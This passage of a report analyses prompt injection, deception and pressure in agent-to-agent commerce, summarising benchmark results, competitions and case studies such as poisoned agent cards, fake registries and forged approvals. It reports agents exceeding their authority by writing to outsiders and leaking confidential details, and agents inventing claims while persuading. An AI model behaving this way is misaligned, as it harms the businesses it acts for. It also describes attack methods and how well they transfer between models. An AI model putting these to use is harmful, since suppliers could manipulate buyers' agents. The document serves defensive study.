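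Models may not always lack an internal boundary between instructions and data. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) treats general prevention as impossible, but that goes further than the evidence on role confusion, which concerns current models that read a single stream of text. Researchers have proposed designs that mark each word's source in the model's internal representation of that word, and one of them may eventually work. Developers can also separate instructions from data outside the model, for example by having one model read the supplier's text and another, which never sees it, choose the actions. Choi and colleagues tested such a design without further data tracking, and a quarter of their attacks still succeeded because the first model passed on false values.

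A supplier can also test its attack before using it on the hotel group. Most of the leading models are on sale to anyone, so the supplier can build its own imitation of a purchasing agent and try hundreds of messages on it before sending one. Testing on the real agent would leave evidence of every failed attempt in the hotel group's inbox. The supplier still can't see the real agent's instructions or reasoning, and it may not know which model the hotel group uses. Whether this works depends on how well attacks carry over from one model to another.

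The hotel group has the most control over the information and authority its agent holds. It could keep the rival quotes out of the agent's context and put a spending limit in separate software. But it can't remove everything, because an agent without the price ceiling can't tell a good offer from a bad one, and one that can't commit to anything has to wait for a person at every step. Removing secrets and authority limits the damage from an attack but doesn't make the model harder to fool.

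These premises concern the model. Some weaknesses in the surrounding software would remain even if the model never made a mistake.

The most serious objection is that newer models resist injection far better than older ones. If the success rate of attacks has fallen far enough, all four premises could be true and the danger still small.

### A public competition with 41 scenarios

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of these attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute, as a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

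In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking email for anything urgent, and the participant could fill in part of one outside source, such as a marketing email. The participant won if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved using tools in areas such as shopping and finance, 15 involved coding, and eight involved operating a computer through its screen. The organisers left four early scenarios out of the final success rates.

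Every model failed at least some of the time:

| Model | Successful attempts in the competition | Success of attacks collected from all models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted, and on Opus in 13 of them. Attacks succeeded most often in tool use, the setting most like a purchasing agent's work, where the overall rate was 4.8%. Forged reasoning was the most successful type of attack, consistent with Ye and colleagues' laboratory findings.

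For the last column of the table, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. None of those collected from the open-weight model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. A supplier that doesn't know which model the hotel group uses can therefore develop its attack on the most resistant model it can buy and still have a fair chance of success. One family of nearly identical attacks, which told the model it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

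Participants knew more than a supplier would, since they could see the agent's whole conversation so far and knew the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn. That seems too reassuring, because the rates are averages over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners, and a few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. Participants also had only one message, whereas a supplier's agent can read the reply and try again.

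### Resistance in late 2026

AI laboratories now publish prompt injection test results in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Many use a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks collected in its competitions. Each of these attacks has already worked on at least one model, so the benchmark's attack success rates are not comparable with those from the competitions.

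In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for the previous version, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Attacks on Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Schneier on Security notes that a single attempt on Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, which followed in September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

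OpenAI's models have also improved quickly. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison, so the two companies probably used different attacks or settings, and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. In OpenAI's own automated tests of instructions hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and Sol resisted 96.23%.

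OpenAI also tested how agents respond to messages that appeared to come from other agents. It gave an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts urged it to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve access it should not grant. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read the board in nearly every run and never followed the instructions. This is encouraging for commerce between agents, but the browsing agent had no need to deal with the board, whereas a purchasing agent has to answer its supplier.

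How the company deploys a model can matter as much as which model it chooses. Attacks on Opus 4.8 working in a web browser succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's May 2026 card. For Opus 5, the corresponding rates were 3.7% and zero, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. One of these safeguards scans incoming data for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. A hotel group that connects the same model to its own purchasing software won't have them unless it builds or buys something similar.

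The objection is largely right about planted instructions, because a single attempt now rarely works on the best models. But the Gray Swan benchmark tests instructions hidden in outside content, so its results don't show how the newest models handle data injection. Data injection succeeded about half the time on a model that already resisted nearly all planted instructions.

### What repetition does to a small chance

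A counterparty can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a success probability $p$ of 1%, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. At the 0.2% measured for Opus 5, it would be about 45%.

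Measured rates grow more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts on that older model, using attacks the benchmark classes as very strong. VentureBeat reports figures for up to 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
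|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one purchasing system in ten has a weakness that lets an attack through 10% of the time, and the other nine never fail. The average success rate is 1%, but 300 attempts on a system picked at random have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If every system let attacks through 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, that chance would be about 95%. A buyer who knows only the average can't tell which risk they face.

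Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A supplier that learns from each reply may have a better chance on its fiftieth message than on its first. In the competition, successes against several models rose more steeply after thousands of attempts, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and were reusing it.

A supplier can also send the same product sheet to 300 buyers. If the sheet has a 1% chance of fooling each buyer, it will fool three on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if most of the buyers use the same model in the same way, their outcomes will tend to be correlated, and the sheet may fool none of them or a large share.

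When the supplier targets a single buyer, it has to avoid getting caught. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of alerting the hotel group, which then stops dealing with the supplier. If the supplier keeps sending messages until one of these happens, its overall chance of success is $0.01/(0.01 + 0.09)$, or 10%. The hotel group could reduce this to about 5% by finding a model that is half as easy to fool, or by keeping its present model and noticing twice as many of the failed attempts.

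## Injection, deception and hard bargaining

To notice a failed attack, the hotel group has to decide which of the supplier's messages are attacks. The sales agent can send four things that might cost the hotel group money: a hidden or false command, a false fact, persuasive pressure, and a legitimate offer or request. All four arrive as ordinary text, often in the same message, but the purchasing agent has to treat them differently. It should never obey the supplier's commands, though it has to weigh the supplier's facts and offers.

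### Two tests

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a kind of social engineering, like tricking people into handing over passwords or money. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple attempts to override a model's instructions. The comparison is fair but too broad for commerce, where each side is always trying to influence the other. A supplier that exaggerates the demand for its lamps misleads the buyer, and a defence against planted commands would not prevent this.

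Two tests separate most cases:

- **The authority test.** Does the sender claim an authority over the agent that it lacks?
- **The reason test.** Does the message work because the agent mistakes it for its principal's word, or because the agent weighs it as a reason?

The principal's word includes the principal's records, so the forged approval from the finance director counts. Anyone with a saved copy of the message can apply the authority test, but the reason test also requires some knowledge of how the agent handled the message.

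| What the supplier sends | Example | Claims authority over the agent? | Why it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| False command | A line, supposedly from the hotel group's finance department, telling the agent to state its ceiling | Yes | The agent mistakes it for its principal's word |
| False fact | A claim that copper has risen 20% this month, when it has not | No | The agent believes it and weighs it |
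| Pressure | A price that expires in an hour | No | The agent gives it too much weight |
| Legitimate offer | €102 a lamp for payment within ten days | No | The agent judges it a good deal |

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of influence that fall in the middle of this table. It defines deception as putting false information into another agent's factual premises, persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings that the other agent takes into its reasoning, and coercion as threatening and imposing costs. This report uses "pressure" to cover coercion and the pushier forms of persuasion.

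The line between deception and hard bargaining depends partly on custom. The hotel group's own agent may write that it cannot go above €105 when its ceiling is €120. That is false, but negotiators expect such bluffs and know not to rely on them. A false fire rating counts as deception because the buyer has to rely on it.

### Five hard cases

Suppose the sales agent replies that company policy requires it to know the buyer's budget before quoting. The supplier has authority over its own quotations, so it may set this condition. This is hard bargaining if the policy exists and deception if the sales agent made it up. Either way, the purchasing agent can refuse or go elsewhere. But if the message refers only to "procurement policy", the purchasing agent may mistake this for the hotel group's own rule and comply, which would make the message an injection.

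Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how much a claim of authority matters. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email the sender claimed that a policy or an earlier agreement authorised the email assistant to reply, and in the other the sender just made a request. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others, so most of its failures required no false claim. A version of the model trained to resist injection did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. Two of Meta's injection filters barely distinguished the two kinds of email.

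An invented stock shortage is deception. The supplier is the proper source for its own stock levels, so it isn't claiming authority it lacks. An agent that pays extra for the "last 10,000 lamps" has weighed the shortage as a reason to pay more. Labelling the message as untrusted wouldn't help much, because the agent already knew who sent it. The agent needs to check the claim or ask another supplier for a quote.

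A forged safety certificate is also deception, because the authority test concerns authority over the agent. The supplier falsely claims a testing laboratory's approval, but a laboratory cannot give the purchasing agent orders. The agent weighs the certificate as evidence about the lamps. The distinction between deception and injection is less clear if the hotel group has told its agent to accept any lamp the laboratory has approved. The certificate then works almost like a command, since the agent has no judgement left to make.

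The tests give different results for a note at the end of a product page that asks AI readers to rank the supplier's lamps first. The supplier claims no authority, and a human buyer would take the note as cheeky advertising. The note gives the agent almost no reason to prefer the lamps, because every supplier wants to be first. If the agent still moves them to the top of its list, it has probably taken the note as part of its task, and the note has worked as an injection. People rarely hide an argument they expect to persuade anyone, so hiding the note in white text on a white page would be good evidence of bad intent.

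An honest supplier can also pass on a poisoned customer review. Choi and colleagues assume this situation in their attacks. The tests then apply to the reviewer. A reviewer who forges an approval from the hotel group is attempting an injection, and one who lies about how long the lamps last is deceiving the buyer. The purchasing agent should treat the text the same way whether or not the supplier is honest, but the supplier's honesty matters a great deal when the hotel group decides whom to blame.

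### Where the tests give no clear answer

The reason test depends on what happened inside the agent, which nobody can observe directly, though the agent's written reasoning sometimes provides evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 an email whose sender claimed to have the user's permission, and the model correctly treated this as the sender's claim. When a later version included a forged message from the user, the model described the permission as "explicitly stated" by the user.

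Forgeries of this kind were very effective. The researchers had an attacking model write emails to an assistant that lacked permission to send anything, and revise them after each failure. The attacker could see the assistant's standing instructions. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The researchers then told the attacker to use only arguments, such as the harm that would follow if the assistant did nothing, and not to invent quotes or agreements. These attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. They reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, but the attacker did not always follow its instructions and some successes still relied on claims that the user had agreed, so even this controlled experiment did not fully separate pressure from injection.

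An agent can also exceed its authority without anyone making a false claim. In another test, a colleague's email contained a task the user had authorised and a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. An explicit rule that external messages needed the user's approval reduced the rate to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The agents that wrote to the outsider had treated permission for the first task as permission for the second.

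The most difficult messages are ones that might be true. Suppose the supplier writes that the hotel group's operations director agreed by phone to take 500 spare lamps at €100 each. If the agent cannot check this, it receives the same text whether or not the call took place. Let $q$ be the probability that it places the order. It then wrongly orders with probability $q$ when the claim is false, and wrongly refuses with probability $1-q$ when the claim is true. These error rates add up to 1 however well the agent is trained. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use a similar argument to show that an agent without a way to verify a claim must trade security against usefulness. They do not prove that unverifiable claims will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can check.

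The claims that matter most for injection, those about what the agent's principal wants, are often the easiest to check. The hotel group can ask its director about the phone call or look in its approval records, but the supplier's stock and production costs are much harder to check because the supplier holds those records. This is a good reason for the agent to treat messages about its principal's wishes more strictly than messages about the goods, even when it cannot tell which are false.

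The classification also affects the choice of defence. To block a false command, the hotel group needs software that stops its agent from treating supplier text as the group's own instructions. To catch a false fact, it needs an independent source. To resist pressure, it needs time to compare offers and a limit it set before the negotiation.

Blame is harder to assign. A supplier that forges the finance director's approval has plainly done wrong, but one that openly asks AI readers to rank it first can reply that it only asked, and that the hotel group chose an agent that obeys strangers. To settle such disputes, the hotel group should keep the original message and the agent's log, because the message shows what the supplier claimed and the log may show how the agent interpreted it.

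### Which kinds work on agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) was an early comparison of commands, lies and sales pressure. In its simulated market, customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. A dishonest business could add one of five kinds of manipulation to its description: fake credentials, fake reviews and popularity, frightening claims about competitors, a basic injection or a strong one. The basic injection was a false system instruction to choose that business. The strong injection was a fake emergency system message that accused competitors of fraud and of causing disease outbreaks.

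| Model | Fake credentials, reviews or warnings | Injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some extra payments to the dishonest business | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b | Credentials and reviews attracted extra payments | Diverted all payments |

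The "all payments" figure comes from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the experiments. It names Sonnet 4 as the resistant Claude model, while the paper names Sonnet 4.5. A seventh model, Qwen3-14b, rarely managed to pay anyone. All these models are now old, and the percentages for current models in the previous section are a better guide to how often planted commands succeed. The comparison between tactics is still useful. The frightening claims and the strong injection both warned customers about other restaurants, but only the injection included a false claim of system authority, which appears to have made a large difference for the weaker models.

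The same experiments exposed a weakness that an honest business could exploit. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave a fast reply an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a slow one. Sonnet 4.5 resisted all the manipulation, yet in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time. Replying quickly is legitimate, so no injection defence would or should stop it. The hotel group can remove this advantage by making its agent wait for several quotes.

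Smith and colleagues tested newer models in a negotiation over a meeting time. Two agents represented different users, and the researchers told one of them to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. When they told it to negotiate fairly instead, it got that slot in 2.7% of runs.

| Tactic | Got its preferred slot | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
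| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |

Pressure often worked, but it also ended many negotiations without a meeting, usually because Sonnet 4.6 offered a compromise and the pushy agent refused it. The coercion runs were shorter, which probably raised their share of failures. Deception ended negotiations without a meeting much less often. A supplier that wants to close a sale therefore has more to gain from a plausible lie than from a threat, at least if it doesn't expect anyone to check. It may also use both. In the study's separate approval tasks, 57% of the agents' attempts at persuasion contained a false claim, although their instructions forbade fabrication.

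Lies that a person would find absurd can lead an AI agent to sell at a loss. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 bargaining tactics for an agent buying coffee beans. Examples included an invented treaty that capped the price and a payment system that supposedly could not pay more. The seller valued each bean at $4, so any lower price was a loss. Familiar pressure tactics mostly failed. GPT-5.1 never sold at a loss in 1,000 ordinary negotiations, but it did in 0.5% of negotiations in which the buyer used the generated tactics. The rate was 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

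These rates leave out milder damage. If a seller would have got $6 a bean but settled for $4.10, the sale does not count as a loss. The invented treaty is also hard to classify, because the buyer claims that a law binds the seller. The claim is closer to deception than to injection as long as the seller's agent treats it as information about the world rather than an order from its principal.

### Agents that do not check

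Deception would be less of a problem if agents checked what they were told, but a study led by Salesforce researchers suggests that they rarely do so unprompted. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios in which agents for different principals had to work together or bargain. The agents used models such as Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private files and tools, and could reach the others only through messages.

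The researchers sorted the problems into 20 failure modes in four groups. Agents failed to find or use a counterpart that could help, worked from inconsistent records, failed to verify claims, or acted against their principal's interests or the rules. Across all the runs, the researchers found no agent that fetched a document again or went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim unless a rule required it. Agents did sometimes repeat a calculation, and they carried out checks that the process required. For example, one agent had to compare a software file with a reference version before approving its release, and it rejected the first file and approved a later one that matched.

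Spotting a lie did not always protect an agent from it. In one scenario, a shopper's agent needed eight tents, and the merchant's agent claimed to have only two, with more due in 18 days, when the warehouse held 40. The shopper's agent noticed that the story conflicted with a public shipping schedule, but it checked only by asking the merchant's agent for the real stock figure. The merchant's agent refused, and the shopper's agent gave up on the purchase, even though the warehouse could have supplied all eight tents in time.

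In an escrow dispute, a platform's agent had to decide whether to refund a buyer $428. The seller's agent claimed that the parcel's destination matched the order, but the seller's own filed record showed a different postcode. The platform's agent did not use the discrepancy and held the money. A conventional program could have compared the two postcodes.

An agent can also harm its principal when nobody has lied to it. In one negotiation, agents for a client and a technology vendor settled a dispute over service failures. They filed matching agreements for $24,000 in credits, and the settlement passed all ten outcome checks, five for each side. But the vendor's agent had told the client that its traffic caused one of the problems, which the vendor wanted to keep confidential. A separate review of the conversation gave the agent four out of ten for disclosure. None of the ten checks covered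 confidentiality, so a company that judged its agent only by the signed deal would have missed the leak. It would also miss a leaked reservation price, which can cost the company money without invalidating the contract.

Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on AI agents to label the runs, with people verifying the important labels, and acknowledge that they may have missed some failures. They built the scenarios to find out which failures occur, so the results don't show how common each one would be in real trade. Still, no agent in this large collection of runs made an unprompted check, which suggests that a hotel group that wants its agent to verify stock, certificates or invoices should build those steps into the process.

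### Genuine sellers that overcharge

Verifying identity does little against a known supplier that overcharges. Srivastava and Paul (2026) work at Gordon AI, a company whose agents make small automated payments. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, they used summary data from 1,647 services and 1,068 real payments to generate test traffic with 20 classes of fraud. In six of these classes, the seller is who it claims to be, but it might add an undisclosed fee, provoke duplicate payments, or charge more than its quoted price.

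The researchers adjusted their detectors to flag no more than about 10% of honest activity, and in the main test the detectors flagged 6.5% of it. They caught only 3% of overcharging, no better than flagging purchases at random, because honest prices also vary. In the test data, 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quote, and the overcharging sellers added between 15% and 70%. Catching more of them would have meant refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate purchases. When a seller took the full price and delivered a cheaper version, the fraud left no evidence that any of the detectors could use.

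The researchers also tested a widely used scanner for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They ran it on four kinds of fraud that might be visible in an agent's reasoning. It caught none of them, although it did identify a jailbreak they supplied as a control. The test traffic was synthetic, with only about 30 examples of most fraud classes, so small differences between the detection rates mean little.

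The median payment was $0.007, so at an assumed cost of $1 per review, having a person check a suspicious payment of that size would cost 143 times the payment. At that rate, running the whole system would cost 7.2 times the value of the payments it protects. Even at $0.10 per review, the system would cost more than those payments were worth. The researchers conclude that for such small sums, a person can only review an agent's overall record, once enough evidence has accumulated.

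This conclusion does not apply to the lamps. The researchers estimate that the system breaks even at a median payment of about $0.05, and that for payments above $0.50 most of the remaining cost comes from fraud it misses. An hour of a manager's time at €60 would be 0.005% of a €1.2 million order, so the hotel group can easily afford a human review of the contract, even if it could not afford one for every paid data query its agent makes.

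### Simple checks on dishonest charges

Models differ greatly in how they handle dishonest charges. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and real payments in a digital dollar. In 26 adversarial tasks, the main difficulty was a seller's trap, such as charging more than the list price or billing again for data the agent had already bought. The other 54 tested calculation, accounting and budgeting.

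| Model | Other tasks passed, of 54 | Adversarial tasks passed, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52 | 20 |
| GLM 5.3 | 48 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34 | 2 |

Sonnet 5.5 did nearly as well as the best models on the ordinary tasks but failed most of the adversarial ones. A company that tested it only with honest sellers could easily conclude that it was safe to give it a wallet. The difference was clearest with repeat charges: Opus 5.5 refused all nine, while Sonnet 5.5 paid them all. Each model attempted each task only once. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the service used to test the models.

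The benchmark penalises any duplicate payment, even when paying twice is cheaper. In one task, a seller asked for another $0.001 for a company filing that the agent had already bought. Sonnet 5.5 paid and failed the task. Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010 and passed, although it spent $0.009 more than Sonnet. The principal might prefer Sonnet's choice for a single purchase, but an agent that always pays a second bill gives sellers a reason to keep sending one.

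Repeat charges and prices above the list price accounted for 112 of the 141 times that a model fell for a trap. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and list prices before each payment. Ordinary software can do both by looking for an earlier payment for the same item and comparing the new quote with the published price. If these checks worked perfectly, they would stop 79% of the recorded scams. They would miss others, such as those where the model pays a lookalike account or accepts the wrong delivery.

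The price check needs a firm price to compare against. A charge above the list price was always a trap in Chen and colleagues' market, but in Srivastava and Paul's data honest sellers often charged more than they had quoted. Negotiated goods may have no list price. But once the hotel group has a signed order for lamps at €100 each, its software can stop an invoice for €112 without judging whether the supplier is dishonest or mistaken.

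## Where hostile content enters a transaction

Checking an invoice against a signed order protects only one point in a purchase, and a hostile supplier can attack at another. Its content can reach the hotel group's agent first through agent cards and registries, and later through catalogues, quotes, documents, messages in a continuing conversation, tool results and payment details. It can then stay in the agent's memory or spread to other companies' agents.

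Researchers also sort attacks by mechanism. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources and divides 284 distinct attacks on AI agents into eight classes, including prompt injection, manipulation of tools, memory poisoning and attacks that spread between agents. These classes are useful to someone who wants to repair the mechanism, but the hotel group has to decide where to put its checks. It can always tell whether a text arrived in an agent card or an invoice. The mechanism is less certain, since two people who independently classified the same 159 attacks chose the same class for only 79%.

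### Agent cards and registries

The purchasing agent reads suppliers' agent cards before dealing with any of them. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that four of an A2A card's 14 possible fields hold free text, namely the name, description, skills and provider. Software that uses a language model to choose a supplier puts this text into the model's context. The card is an advertisement, but the model may treat it as a neutral reference or even as an instruction about which supplier to choose.

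LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a 2025 demonstration, shows how an agent can use its card to win work it is not suited to. A tester from the security company's SpiderLabs team set up four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated text, one gave the weather, one converted currencies, and the fourth was a rogue whose card described it as good at everything and included an instruction to choose it every time. The tester then asked for the value of one pound in dollars. In its written reasoning, the model selecting an agent identified the currency converter as the most suitable, but it chose the rogue. The test was a single question to an unnamed model, so it does not show how often the trick works. A supplier that won enquiries this way would receive the details of every job, including those meant for its competitors, and could answer with whatever figures it liked.

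An agent's card can also sway a model's choice without containing any instructions. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, added a competing copy of a flight-booking agent's card and asked GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model to choose an agent for 106 booking requests. When one card had the same description pasted in three times, the models chose it 89.6% of the time. They chose a card with a more positive description about 98% of the time. Padding the name had the opposite effect, and the models chose the card with the shorter name 96.7% of the time. Both models are old, and newer ones may be harder to sway with repetition. But a seller could find such preferences by trial and error and exploit them through ordinary copywriting, which contains no false claim of authority for an injection defence to catch.

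A poisoned card can also cause a leak of customer data. In Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), a simulated travel agent downloaded and stored other agents' cards before any customer made a request. A customer then asked for a hotel room and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details. The software put the request, all the stored cards and a list of available tools into one prompt. The model followed instructions in one card's description and sent the whole booking to an outside web address, then passed the job to the hotel agent as usual. The booking went ahead, so the customer would probably have noticed nothing. Keysight, which sells a product that tests for this attack, does not name the model or give a success rate.

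The leak also depended on a tool that could send data to any address on the web. If conventional software had restricted the agent to a list of approved addresses, the card could still have deceived the model, but the data would not have leaked.

Hostile cards seem to be rare so far, mainly because public cards of any kind are rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent and included, amid ordinary marketing copy, an instruction for AI readers to make that agent their top recommendation. The labels cover only the text of the cards, so an agent with a benign card could still behave badly. The survey also could not include cards that companies share privately.

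A buyer can check a supplier's card after downloading it and before the purchasing agent reads it. The researchers had a separate model read each card first. This model had no tools or memory, so a card that fooled it could only cause a wrong verdict. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 129, which would shut out nearly half of the honest suppliers. A signature on the card cannot replace this check, because a card with a genuine signature can still contain a dishonest description. The hotel group probably buys lamps from only a few suppliers, so it may be simpler to have a person approve each new card and any later changes to it.

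### Attacks that work on any model

To contact a supplier, an agent may query a registry, an online directory that returns cards or addresses. An attack at this point can succeed without fooling a model. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) examined uAgents, Fetch.ai's framework for building agents. Its software looks up the other agent's address in a central registry and accepts the result without checking a signature. When Louck connected the real software to a fake registry, it sent a test message containing a payment credential to the attacker's server.

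Louck calls such an attack structural, and calls an attack semantic if it depends on how a model interprets text. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be an attack on a platform $P$ that runs a language-model configuration $L$. The attack is semantic if its success probability, $\Pr[\mathcal{A}(P, L) = 1]$, depends on $L$. It is structural if, for every $L$, there is some way of carrying it out that succeeds with probability 1. A command planted in a product sheet is a semantic attack, so the hotel group can reduce the risk by using a more resistant model. The fake registry is a structural attack and would work whichever model the group used, so only a change to the software would stop it.

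The paper lists 33 structural flaws on three platforms. Eight are in uAgents, 14 are in the sample code for the AP2 payment protocol, and 11 are in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and pays them through a blockchain. One of the CoralOS entries is a chain of three others, so there are 32 separate flaws. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on a running system, where the attacks always worked, but established nearly all the AP2 flaws by analysing the code. Three of the AP2 flaws were in the Python version of the sample code but not the Go version.

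Some "structural" attacks are much harder to carry out than others. Nine of the flaws are race conditions, in which an attacker sends two requests almost simultaneously and the software approves both before recording either. They meet the definition because the attack always works with perfect timing. With less precise timing, Louck spent the same payment token twice in 30% to 57% of trials. Other flaws require access to a platform's server logs or control of its registry, which a lamp supplier would not normally have. The hotel group should fix them anyway, but many are more useful to an intruder than to a trading partner.

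One CoralOS attack has a structural part and a semantic part. The platform accepted a false service description from a fake marketplace whichever model it ran, and the description directed payments to the attacker's account. Whether the agent obeyed depended on the model. Louck tested eight models at three settings for randomness, with three wordings of the instruction and 20 trials of each combination, which makes 1,440 trials:

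| Model | Chose the attacker's account |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Most of these models are old, and companies choosing a model in late 2026 have better options. But Claude 3 Haiku, which is small and even older, refused every time, which supports Louck's view that a model's training matters more than its size. A company that chooses a model only for its price could therefore get a very resistant one or a very vulnerable one. The three wordings were fixed, so a supplier that revised its text after every refusal might do better against the models that scored zero.

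### Catalogues, quotes and documents

After discovery, the purchasing agent reads product sheets, certificates, terms of sale and quotations, and it may follow a planted command or trust a forged value in any of them. It might then reveal the buyer's price ceiling to the seller, or place an order that accepts an exclusivity clause deep in the terms.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared entry points within a single system. They built a team of six agents to analyse companies' financial filings, and told the agents to reject unauthorised requests. They tried 50 attacks at each of 14 points and counted how often an agent did something outside its permitted role.

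| Entry point | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | 48% |
| Responses from outside online services | 44% |
| Descriptions of tools | 42% |
| Tool results with altered fields | 38% |
| Messages from other agents | 26–36% |
| Text typed by the user | 16–22% |

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers measured them. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all long out of date, and reported only the highest of the three results for each attack. They also revised attacks that failed in early rounds. With 50 attempts at each point, the gap between 48% for documents and 36% for the most successful kind of agent message could easily be chance. The gap between documents and typed text is less likely to be chance, and it fits the general picture that developers have worked hardest on protecting typed input. The agents all belonged to one organisation, though,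 and there seems to be no comparable measurement for suppliers' catalogues and quotes.

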